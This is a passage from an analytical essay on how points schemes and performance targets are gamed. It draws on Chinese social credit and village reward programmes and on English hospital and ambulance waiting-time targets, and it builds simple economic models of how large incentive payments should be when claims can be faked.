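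A villager could earn one point by working four hours or donating 100 yuan, which values an hour of labour at 25 yuan. Parents whose son was a soldier received points worth 40 hours of work without having to do anything to earn them. A villager with money could overtake one who had only time to give, so a scheme that counts donations will partly measure income.

Meritown got some of its data from banks and the traffic police, but relied on the staff of village and residential committees to report everyday behaviour, such as how people disposed of their rubbish. Liu spent time in three communities there between 2019 and 2022, and the study drew on more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. In *Metricocracy*, Liu (2025) concludes that the city wanted far more data than its officials could collect, and that they responded by recording selectively and making entries up. The summary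 of another of Liu's lectures, *Metricracy*, describes the data as "selectively collected and routinely fabricated".

His dissertation, *Governing Everything*, explains that officials' need for evidence that they were governing well shaped the entries, as did the agencies' practice of producing data only about particular groups and for particular purposes. He compares the resulting data to a zoo, which shows animals in a controlled environment and not in the wild. Careless logging in the example town causes errors that average out over a large enough sample, but a larger sample only repeats the distortion if officials choose whom to record and invent entries to please their superiors.

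Residents mostly cooperated with officials in what Liu calls a performance of governance, though both groups privately admitted that it was futile. The scheme survived because it helped officials' careers. In China's competitive bureaucracy, an official can benefit from running a celebrated scheme even if the scores are meaningless, and the person best placed to report false data would often be harmed by the report.

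This finding suggests that a council can't prevent gaming by keeping residents' rewards small unless the officials who record their behaviour also have little at stake. A resident may have little reason to lie for a discount on her heating bill, but the official recording her behaviour may have a promotion at stake. Liu's summaries contain no estimate of the proportion of false entries, so his work shows that fabrication was common but not how far it moved the average score.

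Chen and Grossklags argue instead that the technology behind social credit, with its rigid and fairly transparent rules, makes the system harder to game. However, they worked from public documents and platforms, which they acknowledge may miss unpublished rules and practices. Knowing from a published rule how many points ten hours are worth doesn't tell us whether anyone worked those hours. Liu's fieldwork is better evidence of how easy cheating is, at least in Meritown.

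There is also stronger evidence of fabrication by the people who record the scores than by residents. The fabrication Liu describes took place inside the bureaucracy. A market in forged volunteer hours is plausible, particularly where the hours help to decide a promotion or a school place, and designers should take the possibility seriously, but it is not an established result of these schemes.

The Chinese schemes are evidence about what happens to records before an AI system receives them, not about what an AI planner would do. MERICS found that social credit was the least digitised of China's monitoring projects and relied heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions. Some cities claim to use complex models that update scores in real time, while others just add and subtract points. A program that adds 2 points for every 10 hours is automated, but it doesn't search for rules or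 shifts that would raise the total. If the town gave its planner a ledger like Meritown's, the planner would start from data that officials had already distorted, then search for its own ways to raise the total.

### Who ends up with the points

People who make the same effort can end up with very different scores. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a 2026 conference paper, examines a scoring programme in Longshan, in northern China. The paper draws on 2,362,201 participation records from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation.

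Longshan residents earned points mainly through city-level activities, which scored high, and community-level activities, which scored low. The two were supposed to differ mainly in volunteer hours, but the people running the scheme applied the criteria flexibly. A small group of residents with more resources took part often, by several routes, and earned most of their points at city level. Most residents took part only occasionally, through the community, and their scores stayed low.

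The most active and highest-scoring residents were "dama", an informal Chinese term for middle-aged and older women, who had plenty of free time and knew the people running the scheme. Working members of the Communist Party, who had good connections but less time, came second. Freelance or retired street cleaners and maintenance workers had time to spare and had taken part repeatedly, but their scores were near zero. The study attributes this mainly to their lack of connections with the people in charge.

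Comparing these groups helps to separate the effect of free time from that of connections, because the cleaners had as much opportunity to volunteer as many high scorers. Since this wasn't an experiment, the cleaners may also have differed in other ways, such as how confidently they used the scheme's rules. But idleness is unlikely to explain their scores.

The sums involved could be large in the example town. Suppose that all 5,000 volunteers really work 100 hours, but 1,000 of them don't know a club secretary and get only 10 of their hours logged. Total credits fall from 500,000 to

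4,000 × 100 + 1,000 × 10 = 410,000,

and each credit is now worth 24.39 instead of 20. A well-connected volunteer receives 2,439 and an unconnected one 244, for the same work. Nobody has entered a false hour. An audit that looked only for invented hours would approve every entry in the ledger, because the error lies in the hours that are missing.

The result also affects any decision based on the scores. A council that wanted to reward its most active residents would pass over the cleaners, and an AI planner that used the ledger to predict who would turn up for a shift would rate them as unlikely to come. If the planner then offered more shifts to the high scorers, the next year's records would appear to confirm its prediction.

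Meritown had a similar imbalance in the rules themselves. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, rural residents faced 28% of the penalties and had 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. These shares presumably cover only rules aimed at particular groups, since most rules applied to everyone. Government workers could also earn points in more ways than ordinary citizens, who mostly depended on low-value rewards such as those for volunteering.

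### Cooking oil, vouchers and school places

Village schemes usually offer goods instead of a rating. *System of good deeds for goods encourages social civility in China*, an article by Zhao, Bai and Qiang from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a shop in Chongqing, in south-west China, where a man with a booklet recording his good deeds exchanged 40 points for a bottle of cooking oil that sold for 40 yuan. He had earned 3 points for a clean yard, 5 for volunteering and 5 for stepping in when two villagers were in conflict.

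According to a June 2023 report, 6,883 villages in Chongqing, or 78.5% of the total, had such a scheme. In Chengkou, one of Chongqing's counties, 58,000 households had collected 23 million points, or about 400 per household, enough for ten bottles of oil. These figures measure the size of the scheme, not how clean the yards are or whether people's lives have improved.

The article does describe some changes in behaviour. One man used to hang his bedding on a road guardrail despite several requests from officials to stop. He stopped after seeing other villagers earn points for keeping the area clean, and later volunteered as a cleaner. In another township, villagers earned points for renovating and cleaning their toilets, and the shops stocked detergent and brushes. A villager there said the points were few and people cared more about the recognition. This suggests that small rewards can work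 without making an act purely commercial, though a state news agency had good reason to choose successful examples.

*Shanghai hands out cash rewards to residents* (Quan, 2024) describes a monthly test in Fengxian, a district of Shanghai. Households in one village got a 20-yuan shopping voucher each month if their homes passed inspection. An 86-year-old woman could qualify by keeping her courtyard clean and not growing vegetables in the green belt outside. A household that passed every month would receive 240 yuan a year, with nothing extra for a yard tidier than the test required. A pass mark therefore removes the reason to keep raising the measure once a household has passed, whereas a running total encourages it to continue. It doesn't show whether the woman was better off with the vouchers than with her vegetables.

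The district also graded groups of residents, and each household's rewards depended on its group's grade. This gave neighbours a reason to help someone who couldn't manage her yard, but also to pressure her or hide the mess when inspectors came. By January 2024 Fengxian had paid out 1.05 billion yuan. Quan's article in the state newspaper *China Daily* reports this as a success, but the amount spent isn't evidence that residents benefited.

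The stakes were higher in Guangzhou, in southern China, where Baiyun District uses points in school admissions for children whose parents have moved to the city from elsewhere. Under the district government's *Rubric for Points-Based Enrollment of Migrant Children in Baiyun District, Guangzhou*, parents get 2 points for each blood donation in the past five years and 2 for every 50 hours of volunteering. Each category is capped at 10 points, and volunteering can earn no more than 2 in any one year. The district's *Indicators and Scoring Sheet for School Admission of Children* (2022) has the same values.

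A parent who gives blood five times and volunteers for 50 hours a year over five years gets the full 20 points. Owning a home in the city also earns 20, and a bachelor's degree earns 30. A year in a job with all five types of social insurance and a housing fund earns 12. The schedule therefore mostly rewards secure work, education and property, and a poorer family can't make up the difference by volunteering.

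The caps limit some kinds of gaming. In Baiyun, the example town's volunteer who logged 3,000 hours in a year would get 2 points, the same as a parent who logged 50. But somebody could still forge records of 50 hours, and 2 points might decide which of two closely matched children gets a place.

Unlike most of the rewards in Macis's review, the points for blood depend on donating, not just attending. A parent whom the clinic turns away apparently gets nothing, so she has a reason to conceal an illness. Pujiang, a county in Zhejiang province, has also given pupils extra exam points for blood that their parents donated. The reassuring results from small gift cards are a weak guide to how parents will behave when a child's education is at stake.

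### The evidence in favour

The most detailed favourable case comes from Xinqi, a village of 767 households in the north-western region of Ningxia. *How Does Points System Facilitate Rural Revitalization?* (2025) reports that streets and courtyards became cleaner, villagers took a greater part in public affairs, and relations between neighbours improved. Some people joined in at first because of the rewards or pressure from others, but later got into the habit of keeping the village clean.

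Villagers elected a committee of three to five people, who inspected households every Friday. A separate team checked their scores, and the committee published the results each month. A point was worth about one yuan at the village's charity shop. In just over a year villagers collected 20,000 points, or 26 per household, and exchanged points for 4,500 items. The reported improvement is more believable than a similar claim about unseen care in private homes, because few people would go to much trouble to forge a record for 26 yuan and everyone in the village could see whether a yard was clean.

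Still, the evidence comes from interviews and observation. The researchers interviewed 22 people between 2021 and 2023, half of them villagers and the rest officials, village leaders or people running the scheme. They didn't compare Xinqi with a similar village that had no points, so they couldn't separate the effect of the points from that of other changes, such as the government's wider campaign to improve rural life. The authorities had also picked Xinqi as a national example, so it is a poor guide to how an average village would do.

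The gains were also uneven. The study found no notable effect on local industry or people's livelihoods, which the scheme was supposed to improve. A villager who attracted outside investment could earn 50 points, worth about 50 yuan, a trivial reward for a difficult task. The scheme seems to have worked best for acts that were easy to do and easy to see, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It is unknown whether the extra cleaning displaced other useful work.

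Residents' approval is hard to interpret. The villagers in the official reports are pleased with their cooking oil and clean streets, and there is no particular reason to think they are lying. In Xinqi, however, people could lose points for criticising the village in public forums or expressing dissatisfaction with its committees. One villager told the researchers that he followed rules he didn't fully agree with, because otherwise people might think he didn't support the collective. The village later introduced anonymous voting and rotated the seats on its evaluation committee, which should make it easier to object. A council that wants to use approval as evidence would need to collect it anonymously from the start and make sure that no resident could lose points for an answer.

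## How public bodies have met targets and gamed them

The English health service can be compared with similar services under different rules, a comparison the Xinqi study lacked. From 2000 its managers worked under strict targets for waiting times, while Scotland and Wales, which had run their hospitals in much the same way until then, chose milder policies. Much of the English data came from the hospitals and ambulance services that the government was judging, so their staff were in a similar position to the town's club secretaries.

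### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, describe three forms of gaming that were common in the Soviet planned economy, and look for them in English health care. To see how they work, suppose the example town's 5,000 volunteers belong to 50 clubs of 100 members, and the council tells every club secretary to certify 10,000 hours a year.

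A ratchet effect arises when officials base next year's target on this year's result. A secretary whose club could manage 12,500 hours has a reason to stop at 10,500, because otherwise the council will expect 12,500 every year after. Soviet managers understood this. Bevan and Hood quote a remark from 1958: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

A threshold effect arises when everybody faces the same standard. Clubs below 10,000 hours try harder, but clubs above it can relax, so results cluster around the target. The council could prevent this by setting each club's target according to its own record, but that would strengthen the ratchet effect.

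Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something the target leaves out. A secretary might fill her 10,000 hours with litter picking and stop arranging visits to housebound residents, which take longer to organise. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2004), the MP Tony Wright quoted an example from the head of the civil service. The government wanted better care of the countryside and had a target to increase the number of farmland birds, but the easiest way to meet it would have been to breed birds in cages and release them.

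The records can be accurate in all of these cases. Falsification means recording something untrue, as when a secretary with 9,700 hours writes down 10,000. An inspector could catch her by comparing the ledger with the sign-in sheets, but he would find nothing wrong in the books of the secretary who dropped the visits. Bevan and Hood include some altered records under output distortion, and the boundary blurs when a definition is vague, for example about whether the bus ride to a shift counts. I treat falsification separately here because it needs different remedies.

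### Stars and sackings

In 2000 some patients in England were waiting more than 18 months for a planned operation. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months, to be met by March 2001, and then cut it by about three months a year, to six months by December 2005. From 2001 it also published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, the local body that runs one or more hospitals. The rating drew on about 50 targets and indicators but depended most on a few key targets, mainly for waiting times.

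Bevan and Hood call the star-rating system "targets and terror", and managers had good reason to take it seriously. The health secretary called the first 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom to run themselves.

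The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, but nobody systematically audited the figures. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, it found errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Patients also remembered longer waits than the hospitals recorded. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. Faulty memory may explain some of that 19-point gap, but probably not all of it.

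### Eight minutes

The government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of category A calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) counted how many English ambulance services met this and other standards. There were 32 services in the first year and 31 afterwards, and they received star ratings from 2002.

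| Standard | Importance in the rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Minor for most of the period | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

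Services improved on the standard that could lower their star rating, but on little else. In Wales, which had the same 8-minute target but no public ranking, the service never reached 75%. The Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too.

Some of the English improvement was false. Health inspectors plotted the recorded response times for every service. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls gradually as the minutes pass, with some random bumps, because traffic doesn't change at the 8-minute mark. In about a third of services, the inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" times of just over 8 minutes to just under. The number of calls dropped abruptly after 8 minutes, and in one case it spiked just before the drop.

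To check whether a drop after 8 minutes was bigger than chance would produce, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls logged between 7 and 8 minutes and extended it by another minute. If the line predicts 90 calls between 8 and 9 minutes but the log has 30, staff have probably changed the recorded times of about 60 calls. One service had spikes at every whole minute, but only because its staff were rounding the times.

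The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so most of the improvement was not due to rewritten times. Bevan and Hamblin worry more about the definition of category A, which services applied so differently that some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in the category and others more than 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues classified a call as category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but the practice would not produce a spike at 8 minutes. There were also claims that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where most calls came from, so rural patients waited longer.

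Identifying an offender didn't reliably stop the practice. The inspectors had found that Wiltshire's ambulance service was one of the worst for altered times. Auditors later discovered that its control room had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, even though its leadership had changed at least twice.

Reaching patients sooner can save lives. Among Scottish cardiac arrest patients whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that this would rise to between 8% and 10% if ambulances arrived within 8 or 5 minutes. Patients benefit only if the ambulance actually arrives sooner, not if a response that took 8 minutes 20 seconds is logged as 7 minutes 50.

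### The Bristol eye clinics

The government set a maximum wait for a first outpatient appointment, but none for the follow-up appointments at which doctors monitor a condition and treat it before it gets worse. According to Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003), managers at the Bristol Eye Hospital met the target by cancelling follow-ups to make room for new patients. They did not need to alter any records. Giving follow-up slots to new patients shortens the wait for first appointments but lengthens the wait for follow-ups, which the government was not measuring.

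A parliamentary committee reported, based on incident forms that staff had filled in for the patients affected, that 25 people had lost some or all of their sight over two years. Bevan and Hood consider this likely to be an underestimate. Wright, who chaired the committee, said the evidence came from an eye surgeon at the hospital and complained that journalists had inflated the number, first to hundreds and then to thousands. The figure doesn't count any new patients who kept their sight because a doctor saw them earlier, so the net effect on eyesight is unknown. Still, people who already had a diagnosis were probably in more danger from a delay than many of those coming for the first time.

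This is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with follow-ups in place of the town's unlogged care. It has also lasted, and the Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2016) asked for compulsory data on postponed and cancelled follow-ups. Marshall (2023), in *Scale of ophthalmology follow-up backlogs and need for better data collection highlighted*, noted that the waiting-list figure in news reports, then 7.47 million, usually covers only people waiting to start treatment. Eye care had more patients waiting for follow-ups than any other specialty. In July 2026 an eye-care company, Newmedica, was still calling for compulsory publication of follow-up waits, according to AOP's *Fixing NHS ophthalmology followup wait lists together* (2026). The company has a commercial interest, but the request is reasonable.

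### England compared with Scotland and Wales

The Bristol case shows that a target can do serious harm, but one hospital isn't enough to judge whether the whole policy did more harm than good. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which set its own health policy from 1999 and didn't adopt the English regime. They measured how much waits changed in each country between the late 1990s and the period from 2000 to early 2004, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one to remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally.

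On this measure, the policy shortened the average wait for a planned operation by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. Most of the 13-day difference comes from Scotland, where the average wait rose by 12 days in the same estimates. The English average fell by less than a day. Both changes exclude a slight downward trend that the model assumes the two countries shared. The 13-day estimate therefore depends on the assumption that, without the policy, English waits would have risen as Scottish waits did. That is plausible, because average waits in the two countries had followed similar trends before 2000, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland grew as well.

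Propper and colleagues then checked whether the targets had harmed other care. Relative to Scotland, planned admissions rose by 11%, while emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays didn't change. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, from a typical 1.7%. Among heart attack patients it fell by 2.1 points, from a typical 15.8%. The waiting-time targets may not explain all of the fall in deaths, since other parts of English health policy were also changing, but hospitals don't seem to have neglected their sickest patients.

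They also compared English hospitals by the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. For each extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more, which stopped their waiting time from counting. Either step can be legitimate, for example if a patient has the operation elsewhere or is too ill for surgery. Propper and colleagues conclude that the extra removals and suspensions probably either reflected better management or were too few to affect patients' health overall. But they admit that their health measures cover only treated patients. A patient whom a manager wrongly removed from the list, and who never had the operation, wouldn't appear in them.

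Wales is a useful comparison with England because it also had waiting-time targets and its health budget grew at a similar rate, but missing a target there had no painful consequences. Welsh managers even believed that failing hospitals got extra money. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, used end-of-quarter counts of the people on each hospital's waiting list from June 1999 to March 2006. They estimate that, at a typical English hospital, the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets each eliminated waits just beyond the limit, and the nine-month target cut the number of people waiting between nine and 12 months by 67%.

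At first, hospitals achieved this partly by making other patients wait longer. After the 18- and 15-month targets came in, the number of patients who had been waiting between three and nine months rose. Besley and colleagues calculate that without this reshuffling, average waits in the first two years could have been up to a month shorter. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

Propper and colleagues, by contrast, report no evidence that hospitals changed the order of treatment. I don't find this very reassuring. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks fell in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy, so the comparison can't show whether the policy caused the fall. Both studies are compatible with hospitals having changed the order somewhat early on.

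### The four-hour rule and deaths

The four-hour rule for emergency departments has attracted the most suspicion. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. They also report that hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of dealing with them within four hours. Another target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for emergency patients who needed one, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

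Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, searched data from all 155 English hospital trusts for signs that hospitals were neglecting unmeasured work or making measured results look better than they were. Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful effects critics had predicted. This is strong evidence against such effects having been large and widespread, but it doesn't rule out isolated problems, such as an ambulance queue at one hospital on a bad night, or harm that the data didn't record.

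*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found side effects along with a large benefit. Every hospital in England had to follow the four-hour rule, and there were no systematic data on waits from before it, so the researchers could not compare against hospitals without the rule. A very large number of patients left emergency departments right at the four-hour mark. The researchers used waits further from the mark to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the rule, then compared that estimate with the actual distribution.

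The rule shortened affected patients' waits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital wards. Many of these admissions seem to have been a way to stop the clock, since the extra patients received little further treatment. The additional admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days among affected patients were 14% lower. After a year the reduction was 3%, which suggests that some of the patients lived only a little longer. Gruber and colleagues give the same figures for waits and 30-day deaths in the version published in 2023.

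The estimate depends on the assumption that patients hurried out before four hours were no healthier than those left waiting. The researchers tested this and found little meaningful difference in the characteristics they could observe, but doctors may notice things about a patient that aren't recorded in the data. The researchers also found that deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, rather than in those with the most extra admissions. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, they caution that this part of the evidence isn't causal. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* describes a study of later data on over 5 million patients admitted in England between 2016 and 2018. That study also linked longer waits to more deaths, with one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between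 six and eight hours after arrival.

By then the four-hour limit was no longer keeping waits short. Hospitals missed it for about 38% of the patients in that study, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*.

The emergency departments' spike at four hours resembles the ambulance services' spike at 8 minutes, but they probably have different causes. Hospital staff can decide to move a patient out of the department at three hours and 55 minutes, and the recorded time is then accurate. An ambulance crew can't choose to arrive at 7 minutes 55 seconds, so a spike there is much more likely to come from somebody editing the log. An auditor who finds a spike therefore needs to know whether the people being judged could have produced it by doing their jobs differently.

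### Veterans' hospitals and job-training centres

American hospitals for military veterans had a target of 14 days for an appointment. The hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, reported that a sample of 226 new patients had waited an average of 24 days for their first primary-care appointment. In an interim report in May 2014, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that these patients had actually waited an average of 115 days, and that about 1,700 other veterans were waiting for an appointment without being on the official list.

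The computer measured a wait from the date the patient wanted to the date of the appointment. In one trick, a scheduler would find the next free slot, perhaps three months away, ask whether it suited the patient, and enter it as the date he wanted, which made the recorded wait zero. Managers' pay awards depended partly on these figures. In their final report in August, the inspectors could not establish that the delays had caused deaths, as some early accusers had claimed, but the false records had hidden how badly the hospitals needed more capacity.

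In a milder example, American job-training centres in a federal programme for people on low incomes earned awards based partly on the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left. Each centre chose that day, which could be up to about 90 days after training ended. Suppose 60 of a centre's 100 trainees have a job when the course ends and another 20 find one in the next three months. If the centre records all 100 as leaving when the course ends, its success rate is 60%. It can raise the rate to 80%, without changing the training, by waiting until those 20 have jobs before recording that they left.

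In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that training centres timed trainees' exits to increase the centres' awards. This took resources away from training, even though the centres could truthfully record each trainee's employment on the chosen day. In the town, a secretary who could choose which month to count an hour in would have much the same opportunity.

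### When a target helped, and what this means for club secretaries

The English waiting-time targets probably improved patients' lives, partly because the measure was close to the aim. A patient in pain is better off if she has her operation in June instead of December, whereas an extra hour of volunteering may do no good.

English hospitals also had the means to do better, because their budgets were growing and they knew the waiting-time limits years in advance. The timetable reduced two kinds of gaming. A hospital that did well in 2002 didn't face a harsher target in 2003 as a result, so it had no reason to hold back. A hospital that left patients waiting just under the 12-month limit would soon miss the target when the limit fell to nine months.

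Neglecting other work was riskier because the star ratings also included deaths within 30 days, readmissions, and surveys of patients and staff, and because inspectors visited the hospitals. Besley and colleagues think this helped to limit gaming. Propper and colleagues add that most people already regarded long waits as a serious problem, so staff may have treated the targets as a shared mission.

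Finally, failure had consequences, though these needn't be financial. In a Wisconsin experiment that Bevan and Hamblin describe, researchers compared hospitals whose ratings they published, hospitals that received their ratings privately, and hospitals that received none. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve because managers cared about their reputations, even though hospitals with poor ratings didn't lose patients.

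Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which were essential. But the council's demand for 10,000 certified hours per club meets few of them. If the council publishes a table of clubs, a secretary with 9,700 hours will feel some pressure even if no money is at stake. She keeps the log herself, so she could close the gap by adding three hours to each of her 100 members' records, which would also draw about 6,000 from the fund.

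The target might have one good effect, since it gives a secretary who is short of hours a reason to log the work of people she used to overlook, like the street cleaners in Longshan whose scores stayed near zero.

The council would do better to set a target for something residents would notice, such as how long a housebound person waits for a visit after asking for one. It can ask residents when the visitor came, much as the survey asked emergency patients. It should also give clubs money to recruit more visitors, since a secretary with nobody to send can meet the target only on paper. And it would need to track the residents who already have a regular visitor, because a secretary could otherwise meet the target for new requests by cancelling those residents' visits, as managers in Bristol did with follow-up appointments.

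## Deciding how much should depend on the score

A hospital manager in England could lose her job over a missed target, while the average household in Xinqi collected points worth about 26 yuan in just over a year. The council in the example town can choose how high to set the stakes. If each credit is worth more, residents will help more, but they will also fake more contributions.

### The best payment when residents can fake

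Let *a* be the amount of real help a resident gives and *g* the amount she fakes, both in units that earn one credit. Real help costs her *a*²/2 in time and effort. Faking costs her *kg*²/2, where *k* measures how hard it is to forge a claim and how much she fears getting caught. Because of the squares, each extra unit costs more than the last. If each credit pays *b*, she ends up with

*b*(*a* + *g*) − *a*²/2 − *kg*²/2.

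She keeps helping until the reward for one more unit no longer outweighs the burden, which happens at *a* = *b*. For the same reason, she fakes up to *g* = *b*/*k*.

Suppose each unit of real help is worth *V* to the town. The payments only move money from the town to the resident, so they cancel out of the total, but the effort that goes into faking is wasted. Net welfare is

*W* = *Va* − *a*²/2 − *kg*²/2 = *Vb* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*),

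which is greatest when *b* = *Vk*/(*k* + 1).

With *V* = 10 and *k* = 4, the best payment is 8. The resident gives 8 units of real help and fakes 2, so *W* = 80 − 32 − 8 = 40. If nobody could fake, the council would pay the full 10 and *W* would be 50.

Now suppose faking becomes easy, perhaps because a program can write convincing shift reports, and *k* falls to 0.25. If the council still pays 8, the resident gives 8 real units and fakes 32, and *W* = 80 − 32 − 128 = −80. She fakes so much more that faking takes far more effort in total, even though it is easier than before. The town would be better off without the scheme. The best payment is now 2, which gives a net welfare of 10. In this model, paying more than twice the best amount is always worse than paying nothing.

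The fraction *k*/(*k* + 1) is also the share of credits that are real, so the best payment is the value of a real unit multiplied by that share. When 80% of credits are real, the council should pay 80% of 10. It could estimate the share by checking a random sample of claims, without measuring *k*. However, the share stays the same at every payment only because of the squared costs. Many people who wouldn't lie for a small reward might lie for a large one, in which case a sample taken while credits pay little would make a higher payment look safer than it is.

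*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) shows how two properties of a performance measure, distortion and risk, affect its use in incentive contracts. Faking is a kind of distortion, because it makes the score respond to something the town doesn't value. Risk comes from random errors in the log, which make a resident's income uncertain. If she dislikes that uncertainty as much as losing *b*²/8, the best payment at *k* = 4 falls from 8 to 6.67.

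### Fixed funds and caps

The council may not notice that faking has become easier until long after it has set the payment. A fixed fund gives some protection because the payment per credit falls as residents claim more credits. Suppose the fund holds 80 per resident, enough to pay 8 for each of 10 credits. When *k* falls to 0.25, each resident claims 20 credits, 4 for real units and 16 for faked ones, and the payment drops to 4 per credit. Net welfare is then 0, compared with −80 if the payment had stayed at 8.

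A cap works better. If the council pays 8 per credit but stops at 10 credits, the cap makes no difference while faking is hard, because the resident would earn exactly 10 credits without it. When faking becomes easy, she reaches the cap with the cheapest mix, 2 real units and 8 fake ones.

| Scheme | Net welfare when faking is hard (*k* = 4) | Net welfare when faking is easy (*k* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
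| 8 per credit | 40 | −80 |
| Fixed fund of 80 per resident | 40 | 0 |
| 2 per credit | 17.5 | 10 |
| 8 per credit, up to 10 credits | 40 | 10 |

The capped scheme is at least as good as the others in both columns. Its advantage is smaller in a real town, where some residents could usefully give much more than others but would have no reason to continue past the cap. It also pays 80 to someone who has done only 2 units of real work. This payment counts as a harmless transfer in the model, but honest volunteers would resent it.

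### When some people are better at faking

If everybody fakes equally well, the council can still tell who has helped most, because faking inflates every total by the same amount. If some people are better at faking than others, a high total can belong to a generous volunteer or to a skilled liar. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight a decision-maker should give to the total when she wants to match what each person gets to what that person is really like.

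In their model, each person has a natural level, which here is the hours she would log without any reward, and a gaming ability. The slope of the rule is how much more she gets for each extra logged hour. She inflates her log in proportion to her gaming ability multiplied by the slope, so a steeper rule makes the log less informative. Suppose natural levels and gaming abilities are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and one unit of slope leads a person to inflate her log by exactly her gaming ability. With a slope of *β*, the average squared error in what people get is then

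(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first part is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the error from rewarding skill at faking.

| Rule | Slope | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the log | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust the log as it was before the scheme | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the slope until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Relying on the old data works no better here than giving everyone the same amount. Most of the improvement comes from re-estimating the slope on data that people have already gamed, and switching from that to the best rule adds only a little. But re-estimation takes several rounds, in which the slope goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and residents would find those changes hard to plan around. If people inflated their logs more than twice as readily as they do here, the slope would never settle.

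Frankel and Kartik emphasise that the best rule does not fit the data collected under it. Once the council has set the slope at 0.59, a slope of 0.74 will fit its new data better, but only because residents game less under the flatter rule. They would game more if the council raised the slope. The council must therefore commit to using less information than it has. A bank that did this would lose customers to its competitors, which a council does not have. An AI planner that updates the rule each year to fit the latest data would undo the commitment, so the council would have to forbid it to change the slope.

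Frankel and Kartik assume that inflating the log does no good, and they judge the outcome only by how accurate the allocation is. Their result also doesn't hold in every setting. If the people with the most to offer find it easiest to raise their totals, a high total can still identify them.

### Thresholds

A council can pay for each credit or give a prize to everyone who reaches a threshold. For the resident in the first model, a prize of 80 for reaching 10 credits has the same effect as the capped payment. But suppose a neighbour has an illness that makes both helping and faking five times as costly. At 8 per credit, she earns 2 credits and receives 16. Reaching 10 credits would cost her 200, so if the council offers only the prize, she does nothing and receives no money.

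Thresholds also give people just below them a strong reason to cheat. Suppose the council gives priority for an allotment to anyone with 100 logged hours. If priority is worth 200 and faking an hour costs 5, it is worthwhile for anyone with at least 60 real hours to fake the rest. The council could raise the threshold to 140, so that cheating is worthwhile only for people who have really done at least 100 hours. Priority would then go to the right people, but those with fewer than 140 real hours would have to lie to get it, and an honest volunteer with 120 would miss out.

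Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which a designer chooses a rule for classifying people, who then put effort into changing what the rule measures to get a better result. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) review this work in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* and credit a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues with showing that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, although an efficient method exists under some assumptions about the effort required. Later papers allowed that effort to differ between people, as it does when one resident has a friend who is a club secretary and another doesn't.

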